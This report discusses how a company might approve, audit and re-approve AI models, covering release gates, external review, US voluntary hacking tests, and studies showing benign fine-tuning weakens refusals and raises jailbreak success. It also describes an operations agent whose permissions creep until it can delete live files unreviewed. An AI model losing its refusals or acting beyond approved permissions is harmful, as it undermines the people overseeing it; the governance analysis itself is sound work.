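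SAGE is still a proposal. Eslamimehr proves that the design has certain properties under stated assumptions, but his experiment measures how ten models answer harmful requests and doesn't test whether release manifests prevent bad releases. He also excludes attackers who trick authorised people. A signature shows only that someone used the approver's key, so it can't confirm that the approver read the evidence.

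Software should therefore be able to reject a release without human involvement, but never to approve one. The people who request releases shouldn't be able to edit the rules. Emergencies will sometimes justify an exception, for example when the new version fixes a serious security flaw. The insurer could require two signatures for each exception, let it lapse after three days and send it to internal audit.

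### What internal audit adds

Internal auditors examine whether an organisation's controls work, and they report to the board rather than to the managers who run those controls. According to the bank regulators, auditors check whether the testing of a model is rigorous and whether people follow the policy, but they generally shouldn't repeat the testing themselves.

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes three levels at which auditors could work. They could check the model, for example whether a test for dangerous abilities measures what it should. They could check the systems around the model, such as logs and access controls. Or they could check governance, including release gates and the use of overrides.

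Governance audits are the cheapest kind, and their findings stay valid the longest, but they can miss technical failures. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Equifax, a credit-reporting company that suffered a huge data breach in 2017. An auditor who had read only the company's risk registers and incident procedures might have been satisfied, but Equifax had left a known flaw unpatched, and attackers got in through it.

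The insurer's auditors could avoid this mistake by comparing the AI tools that are running, according to network and payment records, with the tools that have a current approval. If 40 tools are running and only 37 of them have approvals, three are running without approval. The auditors could then pick 20 approvals and check whether the test results are older than the signatures. Neither check requires deep knowledge of AI, and one like the first might have exposed the Bing trial.

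Frontier companies need more technical auditors, who are scarce. Auditors recruited from a company's own safety teams may end up auditing controls they designed. Outside firms look more independent but would need access to some of the company's most sensitive secrets. Gomez and colleagues favour a chief auditor inside the company who brings in outside specialists for particular jobs and controls what each can see. But limited access can make a review less thorough. When METR reviewed an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage, it relied mainly on the company's answers about its assumptions and didn't inspect most of the sensitive evidence directly.

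Auditors usually return to high-risk areas once a year. Gomez and colleagues cite about one major model release every 110 days, so a yearly audit would cover about three releases. They suggest quicker reviews of six to eight weeks after an unexpected event, such as a deployment without the required sign-off. Even these are too slow for deciding whether a release should go ahead. But the board can use an audit to check whether last year's approvals were meaningful, which should make approvers more careful this year.

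### Decisions from outside the company

Outsiders could in principle be the most independent approvers, but the two main arrangements of 2026 let them examine a model or a report without letting them withhold approval.

Anthropic must get a full external review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a model that crosses the company's threshold for automated AI research *and* the public version omits information a reader would need to judge the risk. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust can also ask for a review at any time, and it must approve the choice of reviewers. Reviewing organisations can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and individual reviewers can't have close personal ties to anyone there.

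Anthropic sends the report to reviewers within a week of giving it to the board and the trust, and asks them for public comments within 30 days. Ordinarily, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have already approved the report by then. The reviewers can embarrass the company but can't stop it. Anthropic hopes to move their review ahead of the board's, which would at least let directors read the criticism first. It also commissions a yearly outside check of whether it followed its own procedures, but not of whether its decisions were good. Williams and Freund conclude that the company will for now be "grading its own homework".

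The second arrangement is the US government's voluntary testing framework. President Trump ordered it on 2 June 2026 in *Executive Order 14409*, published in the Federal Register, and officials completed it by early August. The tests are meant to show how well a model can hack, before the model reaches a wider public (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). A developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.

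The government can't use the results to block a release. Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* quotes a clause under which the order cannot be read as authorising "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". CADE's *White House finalises voluntary AI hacking tests for frontier models* reports that participation gives the government no authority to delay or prevent a launch. If an official found something alarming on day 29, they could warn the company, but the company could still release the model on day 31. Many companies would probably listen, since they sell to the government and want its goodwill.

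The quality of the tests is hard to judge. The benchmarks are classified, and the White House doesn't plan to publish the framework, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Keeping the test questions secret is reasonable, because a published list of hacking tasks would help attackers and let developers train for the test. The reason for keeping the definition of a covered model secret is less clear.

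Axios' *Scoop* (2026) gives part of that definition. The framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks, but it doesn't clearly define either term. It excludes open models, for which a check before release matters most because developers can't recall them. During the 30 days, secure storage, detailed logs and limits on employees' access apply.

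Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft of the framework before officials finished it. Their knowledge was probably useful, but the government will test their models, and outsiders can't see what the companies asked for.

The framework also focuses on a model's release, so it does little about earlier risks. Forlini (2026) reports in *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the government had worked closely with OpenAI before GPT-5.6 came out on 9 July. A check on the public release, however good, wouldn't have covered OpenAI's own tests, which led to the attack on Hugging Face a few days later.

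### Formalities and unapproved tools

Many engineers think approval gates do more harm than good. Approvers sometimes get so used to signing that the gate becomes a formality, and some staff who can't wait use tools nobody has checked. Kokotajlo's broader complaint was that OpenAI's safety procedures rarely seemed to slow anything down. In a 2024 survey by Microsoft and LinkedIn, 78% of people who used AI at work said they brought their own tools. Microsoft had an interest in this finding because it sells approved tools, and some of those employers probably had no gate to avoid, but the figure still shows how easily staff can get a tool elsewhere.

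If a committee receives 60 requests a month and meets once a month for two hours, it has two minutes for each request. A request waits about two weeks on average before anyone looks at it. The committee will approve almost everything, so the process adds delay without much scrutiny. Nirujan and colleagues describe a similar problem with automated monitoring, where staff begin to ignore alerts or switch the monitor off when too many alerts need no action.

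The approval rate can be high even when approvers review requests carefully, because teams that expect hard questions fix their proposals beforehand or never submit the bad ones. The insurer can learn more by counting how often approvers ask for changes, and by testing approvers as it tests its code reviewers. Once or twice a year, an auditor could submit a request with a deliberate fault, such as test results for the wrong version, and see whether anyone objects.

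Having fewer gates is the better response to slow ones. Grouping the low-risk uses would leave the committee's two hours for the three or four requests that could hurt someone. The insurer should also offer staff a decent approved assistant early, since people with a good tool have less reason to paste customer letters into an unknown one.

A default of "no" can slow decisions, so the insurer could promise an answer within five working days. If the approver misses the deadline, the approver's manager should have to decide, and the tool should stay off in the meantime. Automatic approval after five days would be faster, but busy approvers would soon learn that they could let any difficult request through by ignoring it.

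## When an approved model needs a new approval

Suppose the insurer approves its coding agent in March. By June, the supplier has updated the model, the operations team has connected the agent to another database, and the engineer who checked its work has changed jobs. The approval on file still describes the old model, database access and reviewer.

A *material change* is a change to a model, its tools, its safeguards or its use that is large enough to put an earlier approval in doubt. To decide whether a change is material, the insurer can ask whether each piece of evidence the approver relied on might have differed enough to alter the decision if the change had been made first. A new model version affects most of the evidence, while a new colour for the chat window affects none of it. The insurer can use the same question to identify which tests to repeat.

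An approval covers a model, its safeguards and its use because the risk depends on all three. Suppose the insurer would expect 160 password leaks in the first eight weeks of its rollout without a filter, and the filter stops 90% of them, leaving 16. Switching to a model that leaks three times as often, or using the old model three times as much, would raise this to 48. Removing the filter instead would raise it to 160. An approver who accepted 16 leaks hasn't accepted 48 or 160.

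### What each change leaves intact

| Change | Earlier evidence that still holds | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | File checks on the original model; limits that software enforces outside the model | Quality, refusals, fairness and resistance to planted instructions, on the exact new copy |
| New tool or wider permission | Tests of the model alone | Attempts at forbidden actions; planted instructions; the rehearsal for switching the agent off |
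| New user group or purpose | File checks; security tests of unchanged permissions | Tests on the new group's work; effects on the people concerned; capacity of reviewers |
| Removed safeguard | Tests that testers ran with the safeguard already off | Tests of the whole system without it; the decision on residual risk |
| Supplier's update | Limits that software enforces outside the model | Baseline tasks; planted instructions; a new round of planted errors for reviewers |
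| New checkpoint of a model in training | Analysis of threats; the test environment, if its containment still suits the model | Quick automated tests on every checkpoint that staff will use; full tests after a set rise in ability |

Fine-tuning deserves the most suspicion, because a company can do it with good intentions and harmless data and still damage a safeguard.

### Ordinary fine-tuning

Researchers have known since 2023 that training on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals (Qi et al.). In 2024, He et al. found that harmless examples do more damage when the model processes them similarly to harmful ones. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) groups both results with a broader one from 2025, in which Betley et al. found that training on a narrow task could make a model misbehave far outside it. Their models were trained to write insecure code without warning the user, and then gave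 malicious advice on unrelated subjects. That training data was itself harmful, so the result is more relevant to bad data than to ordinary customisation.

The largest recent study of fine-tuning on harmless data is *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026). The study covered 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, and measured how often each version complied with 288 harmful requests. Compliance rose by at least ten percentage points in 84 of the versions.

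Most of the versions used LoRA, a low-compute method that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. Each LoRA run used only 1,600 examples. The table shows the results for seven of the models, with three runs per model and dataset.

| Training data | Runs in which compliance rose by ten points or more | Typical rise |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (general instructions) | 21 of 21 | 22 points |
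| Dolly (general instructions) | 18 of 21 | 22 points |
| Code-Alpaca (programming) | 15 of 21 | 15 points |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) and MedQA (medical exam questions) | 3 of 42 | A few points at most, except in one model |

Before the training, Llama-3.1-8B complied with 0.7% of the harmful requests. After training on any of the first three datasets, it complied with 34% to 59%. When Cao and colleagues retrained all its weights instead of an add-on, it complied with 54% to 84%.

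Even a short fine-tuning run can be unsafe. In the runs that weakened refusals, compliance had typically risen by 9 points after 200 examples, an eighth of the training, and by 22 points at the end. Runs that differed only in their random starting seed finished as much as 26 points apart, so the insurer can't rely on tests of one fine-tuned copy to deploy another made the same way.

Cao and colleagues also looked for the cause. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to tell harmful requests from harmless ones using the original models' internal activity, then applied the same probes to the fine-tuned versions. At the end of the request, the probes still separated the two almost perfectly in every version. Just before the answer began, the separation had shrunk to a median of 38% of its original size in the versions with weakened refusals, compared with 87% in the others. The versions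 that refused less still contained the information that a request was harmful, though a probe can't show whether a model uses it. The result suggests that testers shouldn't treat a model's ability to label a request as harmful as evidence that it will refuse.

Tests of a newly trained skill can miss damage to a model's safety. *SafeTune* (2026) describes a clinical assistant built by training Llama-3.2-3B on 8,000 conversations between patients and doctors. The training barely changed the model's score on medical exam questions, which went from 52.5% to 50.6%, but it cut the refusal rate on a standard set of harmful requests from 87.0% to 57.5%. Blending some of the original weights back in restored much of the refusal rate in under five seconds, with little effect on medical accuracy.

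Behaviour other than refusals can also change. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) compared Qwen3-8B with a medically fine-tuned version on 40 pairs of cases that differed only in the patient's demographic details. The original model gave biased judgments in 6 pairs and the fine-tuned version in 13. With only 40 pairs, that difference could be due to chance, but an insurer that fine-tuned its applicant-ranking tool would still have good reason to repeat the fairness test.

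Fine-tuning doesn't always make a model less safe. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found that one family of medical models, UltraMedical, was consistently safer than the models it came from, while three other families were less safe than theirs. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on selected harmless recordings raised the success rate of jailbreaks from single digits to as much as 87%, though a company is unlikely to pick such a damaging set by accident.

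It is hard to predict which case will apply. In the study by Cao and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B still refused harmful requests after training on GSM8K. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that the same kind of training on the same model and dataset substantially weakened refusals. Different settings or safety tests could explain the conflict. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) found that seemingly trivial changes to the training set-up can produce surprisingly different safety results. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) found that a safety conclusion can also depend on the benchmark and the automated judge, and that judges are unreliable when a fine-tuned model answers incoherently. The insurer should therefore use at least two sets of test requests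 and have a person read some of the answers.

Weaker refusals would do far more harm in a public chatbot than in the insurer's coding agent, because programmers are unlikely to ask the agent for help with a crime. But a model that loses its refusals after training on 200 examples may have lost something else too, and the insurer won't know unless it tests the copy it plans to use. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a safety card with a notice that its results cover one release and don't automatically transfer to models derived from it.

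### Changes that leave the weights alone

A *new tool or wider permission* can make the same mistake more harmful. Suppose an assistant drafts replies to customers and gets one policy detail in a thousand wrong. If the insurer then lets it send the replies itself, the error rate doesn't change, so the accuracy test still holds. But the approver accepted that rate because an employee would read every draft.

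A *new user group or purpose* can invalidate a test even if the software doesn't change. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a European think tank on regulation, describes a hypothetical retailer that buys a tool for ranking applicants to entry-level jobs. The personnel department then uses it to choose existing staff for promotion, feeds it attendance records and adds an analysis of video recordings. That is clearly a material change. The case is harder to judge if the department only lowers the cut-off for the shortlist, using a setting the vendor provided.

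Changing that setting can greatly change the result of a fairness test, so the result holds only for the cut-off the testers used. In the earlier example of the insurer's tool, the women's selection rate was 70% of the men's. With a lower cut-off, the tool might shortlist 200 of the 500 men and 170 of the 500 women, a ratio of 85%. With a higher one, it might shortlist 40 men and 20 women, a ratio of 50%.

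*Removing a safeguard* is the easiest change to assess if testers measured the model without it. They already know what the model can do, so only the decision about residual risk is out of date. The insurer also loses a safeguard if the only reviewer who understands the billing code leaves, even though the software hasn't changed.

A *supplier's update* can affect tools the supplier doesn't know about. CERRE describes a hospital where one system scores patients' risk before surgery, and two others use the score to advise on anaesthetic doses and to set alarms on the ward. The supplier recalibrates the first system, making it more accurate for elderly patients. The scores now mean something slightly different from those used to test the other two systems, so these may perform worse even though nobody has changed them. An adopter needs a list of which tools use which outputs to know what to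 retest after an update.

A developer can't repeat months of testing for each *new checkpoint*, or saved copy of the weights. Meta predicts how a model in training should perform by comparing it with similar models, and uses the model's progress on dangerous skills to decide when to test further. That works for abilities, which usually grow with training, but less well for behaviour, which can get worse while every ability score looks normal. This is why each checkpoint that staff will use gets quick behavioural tests. As a useful minimum, Barrett and colleagues recommend rechecking the main risk-management steps at every major decision to go ahead.

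### How existing rules treat changes

Under Meta's framework, if a non-material change makes a model more capable in a dangerous area, Meta presumes that the model keeps its earlier risk rating and requires safeguards at least equivalent to the earlier ones. The rule explicitly covers non-material fine-tuning, extra software and new tools. Meta therefore does not have to reassess a model after every minor adjustment.

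The presumption is reasonable for the rating but not for refusals, because Meta can't know that a fine-tuned model's safeguards are still "equivalent" without testing them again. The model can go through the same refusal training as its parent and then lose much of the effect after fine-tuning on 1,600 examples.

Meta publishes a new report when it releases a model trained from scratch, when an update uses substantially more computing power or crosses a risk threshold, or when significant changes such as new tools materially increase dangerous abilities. It also promises to update a report after a major incident or a move from closed to open release. Meta compares computing power with the total for the last version that had a report, so many small training runs would eventually require a new report, but it sets no such baseline for new tools.

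SR 26-2, guidance from the Federal Reserve and other bank regulators, focuses on how a model is used. It advises a bank that extends a model beyond its original application to analyse the new use and its limits, and to review whether existing controls can manage the added risk. If the bank has customised a supplier's model, it should document, justify and evaluate the changes as part of validation. The guidance excludes generative AI, but both pieces of advice suit the insurer well. Neither covers an agent whose permissions grow while its purpose stays the same.

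EU law has two tests that are easy to confuse. The first, for high-risk systems such as the applicant-ranking tool, is whether a change is a *substantial modification*. This is a change that the original assessment didn't foresee and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the intended purpose. Whoever makes such a change takes on the provider's duties, including a new assessment, although CERRE points to EU product guidance that doesn't require repeating tests on unaffected parts.

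The other test determines when someone who modifies a general-purpose *model* becomes its provider. According to the European Commission (2025), this happens only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original's figure, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for others. The new provider generally has to document only its own changes, but if the original posed systemic risk, the provider must also notify the Commission and meet the duties for such models.

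Ordinary fine-tuning is far below this threshold. If each example in the study of Llama-3.1-8B contained 500 fragments of text, a run used 800,000 fragments, while Meta trained the original model on about 15 trillion. A company would need to do roughly six million times as much fine-tuning to become the provider. Yet the study's runs raised compliance with harmful requests from under 1% to as much as 59%.

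The Commission's threshold is for determining who must do a developer's paperwork, not whether an adopter should retest. A much lower one would turn thousands of hobbyists into regulated providers. The European Commission's *General FAQ* calls cases above the threshold exceptional and notes that the guidelines aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The EU's Joint Research Centre has described the alternative of measuring changes in behaviour directly, and suggested studies to check whether proxies such as computing power predict those changes, though they apparently don't predict changes in refusals.

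The threshold also leaves a gap in responsibility for smaller modifications. The law firm Orrick, in *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), infers that the original provider remains responsible for their compliance unless the modifier markets the model under its own name. But the original provider may never see the modified copy. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) explains that the threshold doesn't apply to a developer's own later training, because the Commission treats everything after the main training run as part of the same model's lifecycle. A new checkpoint therefore doesn't count as a new model for this purpose, however differently it behaves.

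### Ten small changes

Suppose the insurer approves an operations agent that reads logs and suggests repairs, which an engineer then carries out. Over the next year:

1. The agent gains access to one more set of logs.
2. The supplier replaces the model with a slightly better version.
3. The agent starts to remember earlier faults.
4. It gains permission to run commands that only read data.
5. It can write its suggestions as repair tickets.
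6. The ticketing software begins to carry out approved tickets by itself, on test servers only.
7. Engineers approve tickets in batches of 20.
8. The software gains the ability to delete old files when a disk is full.
9. It treats a batch as approved if nobody objects within an hour.
10. It starts to cover live servers.

The agent began as an adviser, but it can now cause files on live servers to be deleted without anyone reading the ticket, and no one decided to allow this. The last five changes were not to the agent itself, so a register of changes to the agent would miss them.

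The definition of material change covers a series of small changes only if the insurer compares each new version with the last approved one, not with the version just before it. Suppose each change raises the expected yearly loss by 15%, and the insurer requires a new approval for any increase above 20%. If the insurer compares each version with the previous one, no change requires a new approval, even though ten changes raise the expected loss to about four times the original (1.15^10). The second change does require one if the insurer compares it with the approved version, because the expected loss is then 32% higher.

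Real risks are rarely so easy to measure, so the approval should also state its conditions in words. If the insurer's record reads "an engineer carries out every repair", the sixth change violates that condition and needs a new approval, whatever the estimated loss. If the record reads only "operations agent: approved", there is no condition to check the change against. CERRE finds the same difficulty in EU law, where general-purpose systems have no original assessment to use as a baseline.

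For high-risk systems, CERRE suggests that the EU's AI Office could consider periodically checking whether many small updates have together become a substantial modification, but warns that this would add to companies' burden. CERRE's members include Apple and Microsoft, which would bear some of that burden, though it states that its research is independent. Keeping a running comparison with the last approved version takes less work than a full periodic review, and would also help with the frequent changes to developers' internal models that worry Kwon and Casper.

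### Expiry dates or triggers

Some approvals expire on a fixed date, while others last until a change triggers a review. A triggered review can happen quickly, but only if somebody notices the change and admits that it is material, and that person often wants the change to go ahead. A review at a fixed date catches what nobody reported, including silent updates by a supplier and new methods of attack. However, if the expiry date is the only safeguard, a dangerous change made the day after approval goes unreviewed until that date, and the insurer has to retest even tools that haven't changed.

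The insurer needs both, and better triggers allow longer expiry periods. Let *C* be the cost of a retest, *T* the number of days between retests, *m* the number of material changes per day that the triggers miss, and *h* the expected harm per day from each missed change. A missed change lasts on average *T*/2 days before the next retest, so the total cost per day is about

*C*/*T* + *m* × *h* × *T*/2

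Retesting more often raises the first term and lowers the second. The total is smallest when

*T* = √(2*C*/(*m* × *h*))

If a retest costs $8,000, the triggers miss one material change every 200 days, and each missed change costs $400 a day until a retest finds it, the best interval between retests is about 89 days. If better triggers catch three quarters of the changes the old ones missed, the interval doubles to 179 days. If the insurer instead automates most of the tests and cuts the cost of a retest to $500, the interval falls to 22 days.

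The formula is a rough guide because it assumes that missed changes are rare and that a retest finds them, and the insurer would have to guess *h*. It also assumes that harm builds up day by day, which is wrong for an agent that could delete the customer database in a minute. For that agent, narrow permissions matter more than the date of the next test. The bank regulators set no fixed interval for validation; its timing depends on a model's purpose and on how often and how much the model changes.

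If every update needs retesting and committee approval, engineers will postpone improvements, including security fixes. EU law partly solves this problem for high-risk systems that keep learning, because changes that the provider assessed and documented in advance don't count as substantial modifications. The insurer can similarly list, in the original approval, the changes that may go ahead without a new one. For example, the approval could allow it to add up to 50 programmers from the same department, or to install a supplier's security fix the same day if the fix passes the automated tests.

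Each entry on that list should have a limit and a test, and the whole list should expire with the approval. Teams will be tempted to write entries that are too broad, such as "any later model from this supplier", which would allow almost anything.
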